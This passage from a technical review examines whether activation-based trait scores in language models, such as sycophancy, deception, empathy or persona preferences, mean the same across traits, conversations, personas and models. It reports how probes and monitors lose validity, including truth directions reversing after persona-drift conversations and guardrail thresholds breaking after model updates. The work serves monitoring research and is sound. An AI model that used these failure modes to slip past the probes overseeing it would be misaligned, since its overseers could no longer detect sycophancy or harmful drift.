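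Some trait directions unintentionally produce ipsative scores. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across 171 emotions from each emotion's activations, so the differences add up to zero. Unless researchers rescale the directions separately, the projections of any activation onto them also add up to zero, which forces some of the scores to correlate negatively. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give the average correlation for k equally variable scales as −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three scales but only −0.006 for 171.

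Even with a long list, subtracting the average removes whatever all the emotional stories had in common. The readings may therefore be good at distinguishing sad from angry text but poor at showing how emotional a text is overall. Clemans quotes a similar warning from Allport and Vernon about their questionnaire on values, that the highest value of a generally apathetic person may be weaker than the lowest value of someone who cares about everything.

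### Direction length is not a common unit

The length of a trait direction might seem to provide the missing unit for comparing traits. If the contrast prompts for empathy move activations twice as far as those for formality, perhaps the model represents empathy twice as strongly.

A trait's direction is the average of the differences between its trait-showing and trait-suppressing activations, so differences that point different ways partly cancel. Suppose each trait has two contrast pairs. The differences are (6, 8) and (6, −8) for trait A, and (7, 0) and (7, 0) for trait B. Each of A's differences has length 10, but their average is (6, 0), which has length 6. B's differences and their average all have length 7, so B has the longer direction even though its individual differences are shorter.

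In general,

‖v‖ = mean(‖Δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ)

where Δᵢ is the difference for pair i and θᵢ is its angle to v. Length therefore combines how far activations move with how well the pairs agree.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured both in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 500 contrast pairs for each of 36 behaviors. The individual differences were only slightly longer than their average for behaviors that were easy to steer, but much longer relative to their average for behaviors that were hard to steer, as would happen if the pairs disagreed. The easily steered behaviors also had larger individual differences, so a direction's length is somewhat informative, but length alone can't show whether a direction is long because the shifts were large or because they were consistent.

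Length also depends on the amount of data, because random variation lengthens an average, but by less as the number of pairs grows. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that activation differences shrank as they used more examples, even though steering improved.

Their main study covers 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, and talking like a pirate or Marie Curie. For each behavior, they combined five eliciting and five opposing prompts with 20 questions, and built a direction from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then compared the separation between the eliciting and opposing sides with the average trait rating that GPT-4.1 gave to steered responses. The correlation was −0.045, and separation explained 0.2 percent of the variance in ratings.

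This is good evidence against using separation as a ready-made unit, but weaker evidence that separation is unrelated to steering. With 50 behaviors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24. Bas and Novak also describe separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait expression in another. They measured the trait rating after steering, not how much steering raised it, so a behavior that the model shows without steering would count as a success.

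As the steering coefficient increased from 1 to 20, trait ratings typically rose and then fell as the text broke down. A behavior's average rating could therefore depend on how soon its responses became incoherent.

Other measures of the directions do predict steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, behaviors with a higher d′ were easier to steer. Unlike length, d′ accounts for the spread within each of the two sides. Zeng and colleagues used whole directions to predict steerability across 32 traits, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 for traits left out of the fitting. These results may help researchers choose which traits to steer, but they don't put the projection scores on a common scale.

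### Traits that overlap

If the directions for two traits overlap, one change in the activation can raise both scores. How much they overlap seems to depend on the choice of traits. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three sets of traits in three model families, using effective rank, which is higher when directions overlap less. Directions for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular personality questionnaire, had an effective rank of 97 to 99 percent, compared with 85 percent for an ad hoc collection of traits.

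Effective rank is a count of how many separate dimensions a set of vectors uses. The usual definition starts from the singular values σᵢ of the matrix whose rows are the k trait directions. These describe how much the set extends along each of k perpendicular axes. With pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This equals k, or 100 percent, when the k directions have equal length and are at right angles to each other. It equals 1 when all k directions are identical.

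High percentages can hide a lot of overlap. Two directions of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have singular values of √1.5 and √0.5. Their effective rank is 1.93 out of 2, or 96 percent. Five directions reach 97 percent when every pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.3, and 99 percent when it is about 0.15. (Some researchers square the singular values first, which would lower these similarities to about 0.13 and 0.07.)

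This may partly explain why other researchers describe the same traits as entangled. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports that Big Five directions in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-8B depend substantially on each other, and that steering one trait consistently changed others.

Even a small overlap can matter for a ranking. Suppose the unit-length direction for empathy is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the one for formality is (0.28, 0, 0.96). Their cosine similarity is only 0.17. The first entry of the activation responds to the length of the reply, which is irrelevant to both traits. If a longer reply adds 5 to that entry, both scores rise, but by different amounts:

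| | Activation | Empathy | Formality | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | (2, 5, 6) | 5.2 | 6.3 | Formality |
| Long reply | (7, 5, 6) | 8.2 | 7.7 | Empathy |

Researchers sometimes remove overlap between directions by Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization, which keeps the first direction and subtracts from each later one whatever it shares with those before it. In the example, keeping the empathy direction fixed changes the formality direction to about (0.18, −0.14, 0.97). The two directions are now at right angles, but the longer reply still raises the formality score by 0.9, down from 1.4. The procedure doesn't guarantee independent scores, because orthogonal directions can respond to the same irrelevant feature. The result also depends on which trait comes first.

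Orthogonalization doesn't reliably separate traits in behavior either. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that it made a negligible difference to behavior, and Bhandari and colleagues still found cross-trait effects after orthogonalization. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that strict orthogonalization substantially weakened steering, so it orthogonalized only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

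Some of the overlap between trait directions may come from the traits themselves. *PERSONA* (2026) defines an agreeable personality as cooperative, empathetic and trusting, so ranking empathy against agreeableness would compare a part with the whole. Related traits also tend to occur together in people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) built directions for 16 questionnaire subscales, such as empathic concern and loneliness, and compared the similarities between directions with the correlations between the same subscales among 272 Taiwanese students. The two patterns correlated at 0.66 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but at only 0.13 in the version without instruction tuning. In the tuned model, removing all overlap would probably make the directions less like human traits.

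### Unequal reliability and missing traits

A ranking can also reflect how well researchers estimated each direction. Hsu and colleagues checked their estimates for a steering experiment in Llama 3 8B Instruct by building each direction twice, from separate halves of the data. Only 9 of the 16 directions met the minimum reliability for inclusion, 0.3. That minimum is low. If they measured agreement by cosine similarity, the two versions of a direction that just met it would have a similarity of about 0.18.

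Their method may have made some traits harder to capture than others. Each prompt described a person through answers to 114 questionnaire items. To build a direction, they set one subscale's items to the highest or lowest answer and chose the other answers at random. This set 20 items for loneliness but only two for each Big Five trait, so the Big Five traits had a weaker signal and more noise.

An unreliable direction tends to give smaller scores. Random errors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always at right angles to the true direction, so a reliability of ρ corresponds to a cosine similarity of √ρ between the estimated and the true direction. If the activation moves one unit along the true direction, the score rises by 0.95 when the reliability is 0.9 and by 0.55 when it is 0.3. If two traits had these reliabilities, a response that moved equally far along both true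 directions would seem to show much more of the reliably measured trait.

The reliability of a direction is separate from the reliability of scores on it, and ranking two traits makes demands on both. For two equally variable scores, the reliability of their difference is

(average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If two trait scores each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Closely related traits are therefore the hardest to rank against each other.

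Some traits can't be ranked because no direction was found for them. Zeng and colleagues got no "evil" direction from gpt-oss-20b's own responses, so a list of that model's strongest traits would omit evil regardless of how the model represents it. Safety training probably makes such gaps most common among the traits safety researchers care about most.

The direction borrowed from a fine-tuned variant only partly fills the gap. Steering the original model with it raised the average evil rating to as much as 61.6 out of 100, so it clearly affects behavior. But the standard deviation was 44.4, close to 48.6, the largest possible for that average, so most responses must have been either very evil or harmless. Another trait could have the same average if every response showed it moderately.

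### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits into three classes, using judge ratings of responses with and without steering. They call a trait natural if the model already expresses it strongly, steerable if steering brings it out, and intractable if neither happens or if they cannot build a usable direction. They measure the effect of steering by the gain, which is the average rise in rating at the strongest setting across the layers they tested.

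| Class | Rating without steering | Gain from steering | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 | At most 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable direction | 1 | 6 |

The boundaries are rough. Moving the cutoff for the gain to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits per model. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b had a rating of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, which fits none of the definitions. (They treated it as steerable.)

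Traits can rank differently by how strongly a model shows them by default and by how much steering changes them. Empathy is classed as natural in both models. Steering gpt-oss-20b toward empathy lowered its empathy rating by 8.4 points on average, while steering it toward hyperbole raised its hyperbole rating by 45.5. Hyperbole therefore ranks far above empathy by steering effect, although the model shows much more empathy by default. A trait rated 90 has only ten points left to gain, so a small gain can mean that the trait is already strong.

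A steering strength of 2.5 also moves activations further for a trait with a longer direction, because Zeng and colleagues add multiples of the unscaled direction. Scaling every direction to length one would make the distances equal, but moving activations the same distance might not change each trait by the same amount.

### A shared behavioral scale

The strongest case for ranking traits by amount is based on behavior. For each trait, researchers would collect responses at several levels of intensity, record their projection scores, and have a judge rate each response from 0 to 100 for that trait. They could then fit a curve from score to rating and use it to convert new scores. Suppose empathy scores of 2, 4 and 6 correspond to ratings of 20, 50 and 80, and formality scores of 1, 2 and 3 to ratings of 30, 50 and 70. A reply that scores 5 for empathy and 2.5 for formality would then get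 ratings of 65 and 60.

Because each trait has its own curve, differences in the directions' lengths and zero points don't matter. Using several levels also makes it possible to check whether the curve is straight, which can't be checked with PVNI's two calibration points.

Some evidence suggests that usable curves exist. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared ways of steering small Llama models and found that only adding a direction to the activations reliably both strengthened and weakened all five Big Five traits. *The Steerable Self*, a similar comparison, reports a consistent response in both directions, with ratings rising by about 25 percent at the best layer. But Bas and Novak's ratings rose and then fell as steering got stronger. With a curve like that, two very different projection scores can get the same converted rating. Prompts that ask for different intensities of a trait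 may be a safer basis for calibration, because the responses are closer to those that researchers want to score.

The harder problem is that the conversion assumes a judge's rating of 65 for empathy means as much as a 65 for formality. Bas and Novak wrote a separate rating guide for each trait, as did Zeng and colleagues, and nothing ensures that the guides are equally demanding. If the judge rates empathy ten points more generously than formality, the reply in the example is actually more formal than empathetic. The calibration would reproduce this error because it treats the ratings as correct.

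Brown and Maydeu-Olivares describe further problems with human ratings that could also affect a model judge. Raters differ in how they interpret the labels on a scale and in how willing they are to use its ends. They also show a halo effect, giving someone high ratings on everything because of one important quality. A halo effect could have contributed to Zeng and colleagues' results, in which all nine traits they chose for AI agents, including resourceful, collaborative and ethical, came out as natural in both models. The judge might have rated the responses highly on all nine traits because they were good overall.

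Zeng and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against GPT-4.1-mini on three traits and found similar curves. They didn't check the other 50 traits, and gpt-oss-20b was also one of the two models they studied. Even if the judges agreed on every trait, that wouldn't show that traits can be ranked against each other, since both judges could score the same trait more leniently than the others.

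Researchers could instead ask the judge which of two statements describes a reply better, such as "responds to the user's feelings" or "uses formal language". Brown and Maydeu-Olivares note that forced choices reduce halo effects. In one study of managers rating employees, forced choices raised correlations with related personality traits by as much as 50 percent. To avoid ipsative scores, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares use item response theory to model how people choose between statements. Chawota (2026) found in *It's All Relative* that such scoring reduced ipsativity but didn't fully remove it unless some groups of statements were unequally desirable.

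Forced choice doesn't create a common unit either, because the choice depends on how strong each statement is. For example, "uses formal language" is easier to satisfy than "responds to the user's deepest feelings". Item response models can account for this when comparing respondents, but like the factor model, they leave each trait with its own scale. Their scores therefore show a respondent's position on each trait, as the z-scores in a profile do.

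To compare amounts, researchers would have to tie both traits to the same observable outcome. For example, they could ask a panel of readers to describe each reply in their own words, then count how many mention empathy and how many mention formality. "More empathetic than formal" would then mean that more readers mentioned empathy than formality. This is a narrower claim than most people would take from the phrase, but it uses the same unit for both traits, and researchers could test whether projection scores predict it.

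## Does a score mean the same in another prompt, persona or conversation?

A monitor that tracks sycophancy through a conversation can keep the model, layer and direction fixed. If the score rises from 3 to 4 between the second turn and the tenth, the model may have become more sycophantic, which is a change in the factor model's trait level θ. The conversation's topic, length, format or language may instead have changed in a way that shifts activations along the direction, which moves the zero point, or intercept τ. Or the model may represent sycophancy differently by the tenth turn, which is a change in the loading λ.

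### How each change would look on a plot

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by scoring several replies in each context and plotting the projection scores against judge scores. In this invented example, each context has three replies:

| | Judge scores | Projection scores | Mean projection | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turns | 20, 40, 60 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 + 0.05 × judge score |
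| Later turns, more of the trait | 40, 60, 80 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 + 0.05 × judge score |
| Later turns, shifted zero point | 20, 40, 60 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 2 + 0.05 × judge score |
| Later turns, changed encoding | 20, 40, 60 | 2.5, 4, 5.5 | 4 | 1 + 0.075 × judge score |

The mean projection rises from 3 to 4 in all three cases. If the trait has increased, the new points lie further along the old line. If the zero point has shifted, they lie on a parallel line. If the encoding has changed, they lie on a line with a different slope.

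The slope can also fall to zero or become negative. In the toy model, the unit-length empathy direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If one unit of empathy adds (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the activation, the loading is 1. If it adds (0.8, −0.6, 0) when the model plays a certain persona, the loading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The score then no longer changes with empathy, even though empathy moves activations as far as before.

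The plot works only if the replies in each context vary enough to estimate a slope and the judge applies the same standard in both contexts. If the judge scores replies ten points higher in long conversations, the data for later replies shift to the right, which looks like a drop in the zero point.

Karny and colleagues' intensity test gives a similar plot, with intended intensity instead of judged behavior. But researchers would need to plot a separate line for each context to detect the changes in the table.

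Checking whether a score means the same in two settings requires the fitted line, because a correlation doesn't give its slope. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) projected people's own language onto directions for depression, anxiety and worry. The scores agreed well with clinical questionnaires when people chose words or wrote words and phrases, and less well when they wrote free text. The weaker correlation could come from a flatter slope or from more scatter around the same slope. Only a flatter slope would mean that the same difference in score represents a different amount of depression.

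### When a conversation reverses a direction

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of a direction changing its behavior within a conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each answer already filled in, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a classifier on these activations to get a direction that separates factual answers from false ones. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the factual answer's score, then added up the differences to get a margin. A shifted zero point changes both scores equally and cancels out, so it can't explain a change in the margin.

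In a first test, the model was told that it was "opposite day" and shown a few wrong answers. The margin became negative, but the model's behavior also reversed, and its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent. The direction may have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so the new direction had to separate true from false regardless of the instructions. They then replayed two existing conversations to the model, one about whether it is conscious and one in which it praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

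| Questions | Conversation | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy afterwards | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly the same |
| General facts | Chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly the same |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Reversed |
| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Reversed |

In addition to the reversal, the zero point moved. Factual and false answers both shifted somewhat toward the non-factual end after the consciousness conversation.

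If the direction is supposed to measure whether a statement is true, the reversal means the encoding changed, because the facts about chakras were the same at the end of the conversation. If it is supposed to measure whether the model's current role would affirm the statement, the direction still works and has detected a real change. Some evidence supports the role explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed, but it hardly moved after a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun.

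At the end of the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier answers. The margin on chakra questions partly recovered. The margin on general questions fell, but accuracy on them stayed at 94.8 percent, so the projection changed with almost no change in behavior. Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, and the researchers suggest that the model may have become less confident.

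An earlier conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. With no earlier conversation, pushing along a direction taken from the token before the answer made Gemma say "yes" more often. The same push still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made Gemma say "no" more often. The study covers only a few conversations, and the changes in the margin were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

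### Trait directions rebuilt under personas

Rebuilding the direction in the new context can also reveal a change in encoding. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) tested this for several traits while the model played different personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also matched differences in steering effects and probe performance. According to the paper, probes built on the default assistant may get worse as the model moves away from that persona, which is when monitoring matters most.

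A trait's direction can change between personas even if the model encodes the trait in the same way. An assertive pirate and an assertive lawyer write different sentences, and subtracting averages would pick up some of that difference, just as Noël's directions picked up the framing of the prompts. Random error would also make the rebuilt directions differ, but not consistently across traits.

### A preference direction that partly transfers

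Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction that still carries information when the persona changes. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and converted the choices into utilities, numbers for how much the model favors each task. They fitted a direction that predicts the utilities from activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, changes in score on related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

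They then applied this direction, built without any persona prompt, to six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel character called Damien Kross. The cruel persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's. If the direction represented only what the assistant would choose, its correlation with the cruel persona's utilities should have been about as low, but it was +0.24. Directions built for one persona also beat the equivalent baseline on every other persona (42 combinations).

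The transfer is modest, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in the cruel persona's utilities. When Gilg and colleagues took a direction from one of the six personas and applied it to another, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the second persona's utilities and 0.67 with the first's. Such a score therefore predicts the utilities of the persona that supplied the direction better than those of the persona the model is playing. A conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the later paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits these numbers better.

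Transfer also depends on how the model acquires the persona. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the assistant's direction correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's direction correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's utilities. However, transfer beat the baseline for 11 fine-tuned characters in a small Llama model, so fine-tuning doesn't always prevent it.

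### Why the two results are compatible

Gilg and colleagues also fitted a new direction for each persona, and these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. When they kept the assistant persona and removed one of the five task sources, the similarity to the original direction was always at least 0.70. Changing the persona therefore changed the fitted direction much more than removing a task source did, which is consistent with *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*.

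Two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still give similar scores if some entries of the activation vector vary much more than others. Suppose three entries vary independently, with variances of 16, 1 and 1. The directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.2, but scores on them correlate at 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8, because the first entry mostly determines both. Uneven variance seems a better explanation than the one Gilg and colleagues give, which is that large networks can encode one activation direction through many settings of their weights. A probe's weights are themselves a direction in activation space, so two probes with different weights have different directions.

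Two directions can have similar steering effects even when their cosine similarity is low. *Playing Devil's Advocate* found that directions for roles such as a skeptic were about as effective at steering sycophancy as a sycophancy direction, although their absolute cosine similarities with it were all below 0.17.

In the work on both trait directions and preferences, the direction changes with the persona. In the preference work, the old direction still has some predictive value. Neither result shows that a score of 2 means the same under two personas. Gilg and colleagues estimate each persona's utilities separately, so each set has its own zero and unit, and a correlation does not depend on either. The evidence supports using the direction to predict which tasks a persona will prefer, but not to compare how strongly two personas prefer a task.

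The same limit applies to their most striking result. They filled in replies that carried out 500 harmful tasks and 500 matched benign ones, and read the score at the end of each reply. The harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than the benign ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 higher with the cruel persona. A direction fitted to a separate text-embedding model did not reverse on the same conversations (its difference went from −3.23 to −1.01), and a persona with no preference for harm reduced the gap without reversing it. This is good evidence that the score follows the current persona's preferences. But the reversed gap was only a quarter as large as the original, which could mean that the cruel persona's preference is weaker or that the loading is smaller. The clear reversal also appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in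 both models, the gap shrank toward zero.

### Probes in persona coordinates

If a direction fails in new contexts because it depends on details of the original data, a restricted set of directions might transfer better. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested this for deception and sycophancy in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For deception, they had the models answer questions as 8 deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, 7 honest ones, such as a fact checker, and a default assistant. They averaged each persona's activations and found the three directions along which the averages varied most. An activation's scores on these directions are its persona coordinates.

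They trained one set of probes on the three persona coordinates and another on the full activations, then tested each probe on datasets it was not trained on. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, the probes trained on persona coordinates did better for most combinations of training and test data. These probes sometimes did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as we would expect if the discarded dimensions held details specific to that dataset.

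The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and persona coordinates improved transfer between the clusters. The split is a problem for using a single sycophancy score, because the model may represent flattering a user and accepting a user's false claim differently.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with personas. The smallest dataset has 84 training examples, which a probe with thousands of weights can overfit far more easily than a probe with three coordinates. Mahadik and Skapars included random subspaces as a control for the combined deception and sycophancy axis, which helps separate the effect of personas from the effect of using fewer dimensions. Individual results are also noisy. The smallest test set has 22 examples, so an AUROC of 0.7 on it has a standard error of about 0.11. AUROC doesn't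 depend on a score's zero point or unit, so even perfect transfer would not show that these stayed the same.

### Emotion directions from stories and faces

The material used to build a direction can matter as much as the context in which researchers apply it. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built directions for six emotions in models that take images as well as text. They used seven sources: stories by three language models, two collections of photographed faces, and artificial portraits and scenes. Within a single model, the story-based and image-based directions for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31.

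The relationships among the emotions carried over better than the directions did. Xing and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities among the six directions from one source with the pattern from another. Median agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 between sources within one model and 0.95 between models for the same source, so the choice of stories or pictures changed the pattern more than the choice of model did. A second measure, linear CKA, gave a median of 0.90 between sources, but this is weak evidence of agreement because linear CKA is close to 1 even for two unrelated sets of six directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

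RAF-DB, a collection of faces, accounted for much of the disagreement. Its disgust direction was closer to happiness than the disgust directions from the other sources were, and its fear direction was closer to anger. A disgust score built from RAF-DB would therefore be more likely to rise when the model processes something happy.

Story-based directions still steered how the models interpreted faces about as well as image-based ones did. In Qwen3-VL, an image-based direction raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered the others by 1.43 on average, and story-based directions had similar effects. Similar steering effects don't make the two sets of scores interchangeable.

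### Behavior also depends on the format

A plot of projection against behavior needs a measure of behavior that is comparable across contexts. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested how much prompt format affects questionnaire answers in 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about manipulative and callous traits. They combined five personas with five versions each of the persona wording, task instruction, item wording and answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). This gave 3,125 prompts per item, and they recorded the probability of each answer for every prompt.

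Prompts with the same meaning often got different answers. On the Big Five items, which have a five-point scale, the average distance between the answer distributions for these prompts ranged from 0.50 points in one model to 1.05 in another. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols changed the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did.

Schwager and colleagues also found that, for many items, these four irrelevant components accounted for more than half of the explained variation, with the choice of persona accounting for the rest. Half is a low threshold because the four would account for 80 percent if all five components mattered equally. At 50 percent, each irrelevant component matters on average only a quarter as much as the persona. The personas may also have been too weak a signal. One describes a 28-year-old who likes photography and yoga and puts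 off financial reviews, which implies little about many of the traits.

A model that hardly reacts to rewording isn't necessarily robust. Schwager and colleagues say the smallest models showed near-zero effects because they failed to process the reworded part of the prompt.

These results concern answers rather than activations, but they make the plot harder to interpret. If a change of format raises both the projection and the questionnaire score, the points can move along the old line, just as they would if the trait had increased. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the instruction and option symbols the same in both contexts, or by averaging over the same set of versions in each.

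### What a monitor can infer from a rise

A rise in the score during a conversation directly shows only that activations moved along the trait direction, but it can still be a useful warning. Lu and colleagues found that deviations along their Assistant Axis predict when a model will slip into harmful or bizarre behavior, and a monitor can use such a prediction to flag conversations even when the reason for the change is unknown. Concluding that the trait itself increased, and by how much, requires control texts.

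One control is a reply with a constant amount of the trait, such as a plain factual answer, inserted at both points in the conversation. If s is the score of the model's reply and c is the score of the control, the adjusted rise is

(s_late − s_early) − (c_late − c_early)

If the model's reply goes from 3 to 4 while the control goes from 1 to 1.8, subtracting the control's rise leaves only 0.2 to explain. The subtraction removes a shift in the zero point if that shift affects both texts equally.

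Controls that leave out the conversation's topic can miss a change in encoding. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the margin on general factual questions stayed about the same while the margin on the conversation's own topic reversed, so a control using only the general questions would not have shown the reversal. The controls therefore need to include texts on that topic, with both high and low levels of the trait.

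For sycophancy, a researcher could write one clearly sycophantic and one clearly frank reply to the same user message, insert each at the same point in the conversation, and see where the model's own reply scores between them. Suppose the frank and sycophantic replies score 1 and 5 early in the conversation and 2 and 6 later. If the model's score rises from 3 to 4, it is still halfway between them. If the sycophantic reply scores lower than the frank one, the direction has reversed and the monitor should not use it there. As with PVNI, the calculation cancels the intercept and the loading, but only if the inserted replies are as sycophantic at the later point as they were at the earlier one. They may not be, because agreeing with a user can be flattery at the start of a conversation but justified by the tenth turn.

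The other controls depend on what changed. A persona can be compared with a neutral one of the same form. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), for example, compares each "You are a {persona}" prompt with one that only specifies a person. For a new topic or language, the control should match the original text in length and format. Small edits are especially informative. Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography from liking something to disliking it. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the score for the related task changed more than the score for any of the other 49 tasks. A shift caused by length or format is unlikely to produce that result.

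Alarm thresholds may also need resetting when developers update a model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes whose false-alarm rates changed after such updates. Resetting the threshold on examples known to be harmless restored the intended rate, but estimates from live traffic were biased or could be thrown off by changes in how common harmful requests were. A monitor that resets its zero point from recent conversations runs the same risk. If the model has become more sycophantic in all of them, subtracting their average score removes the increase that the monitor was supposed to detect.

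## Can a trait score be compared between models?

A researcher can keep the model and the trait direction fixed within one conversation. Comparing Llama with Qwen changes both, so the difference between their scores reflects other differences between the models as well as the trait.

### Why raw scores have no common coordinates

A direction from one model often can't be applied to another. A dot product requires two vectors with the same number of entries, and activations have 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B but 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Even when the numbers match, the hundredth entry in one model has no particular relation to the hundredth entry in a separately trained model.

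Layers don't correspond between models either. Researchers usually match them by relative depth, but *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models on the same short texts and found that even the four transformers looked unlike one another in their middle layers, where researchers often read trait scores. Model families also split text into tokens differently, so an average over the last eight tokens can cover different words in two models.

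Activation lengths differ greatly between models. In the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, which were at about the same relative depth in each model, a typical activation had a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A projection onto a direction of length one can't exceed the length of the activation, so a score of 20 would be impossible for a typical Llama activation and negligible in Gemma.

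Two models can even behave identically and give different scores. Elhage and colleagues' point about rotating the activation space holds exactly in most current models because of how they normalize activations. Before a layer reads the residual stream, an operation called RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so for any rotation R

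RMSNorm(Rh) = R · RMSNorm(h)

A developer could therefore apply R in every matrix that writes to the stream and undo R in every matrix that reads from the stream. *ARO* (2026) describes this as an exact symmetry of the whole transformer, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite models with the older LayerNorm so that they have this symmetry too.

In the toy model, moving every entry one place to the right, and the last entry to the front, is a rotation. It turns the activation (4, 3, 11) into (11, 4, 3), and the score on the old direction (3, 4, 0) rises from 4.8 to 9.8 even though the model's behavior is unchanged. If the researcher rebuilds the direction from the rotated activations, it becomes (0, 3, 4) and the score returns to 4.8.

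### A common recipe without a common unit

Rebuilding the direction in each model, as most researchers do, corrects for rotation but not for scale. Suppose a developer multiplies the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the residual stream by 10. Every activation becomes ten times longer, but RMSNorm removes the factor before any layer reads it, so the model's outputs stay practically the same. The rebuilt direction also becomes ten times longer, but dividing by its length cancels the increase. The toy activation, now (40, 30, 110), therefore scores 48 instead of 4.8.

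Dividing scores by the mean activation norm would fix this example. It works less well between real model families, judging by Sadeghi and Becker's steering experiments, which measured how much a push disturbs a model's predictions on unrelated sentences. Pushing by 10 percent of the activation's norm in Llama and Qwen disturbed predictions about as much as pushing by 1 percent in Gemma. A likely reason is that a few huge entries make up most of the norm of Gemma's activations, as Martorell and Bianchi's results for other Gemma 3 models suggest.

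Interpolating between two calibration prompts avoids using a vector norm, but makes the unit depend on how strongly each model responds to those prompts. Even with PVNI's correction for this, Llama and Qwen ranked in the opposite order on extraversion from their order under direct judging. Results also depend on the recipe chosen, since different framings in Noël could make evaluation awareness appear to rise or fall with model size.

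### How three models arrange the same characters

Researchers can avoid coordinates by comparing how models arrange the same set of things. Lu and colleagues come closest to doing this for traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, using five system prompts per character and the same 240 questions. After a judge removed responses that were out of character, they averaged the activations for each character into a role vector. They then subtracted the mean of all role vectors and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most.

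To compare a component between models, they computed its cosine similarity with every role vector in each model, which gives one number per role per model, and correlated the two lists. (They call these numbers role loadings, but they are not the loadings λ of the factor model.)

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the others | Rough interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 | From fantastical characters to Assistant-like roles |
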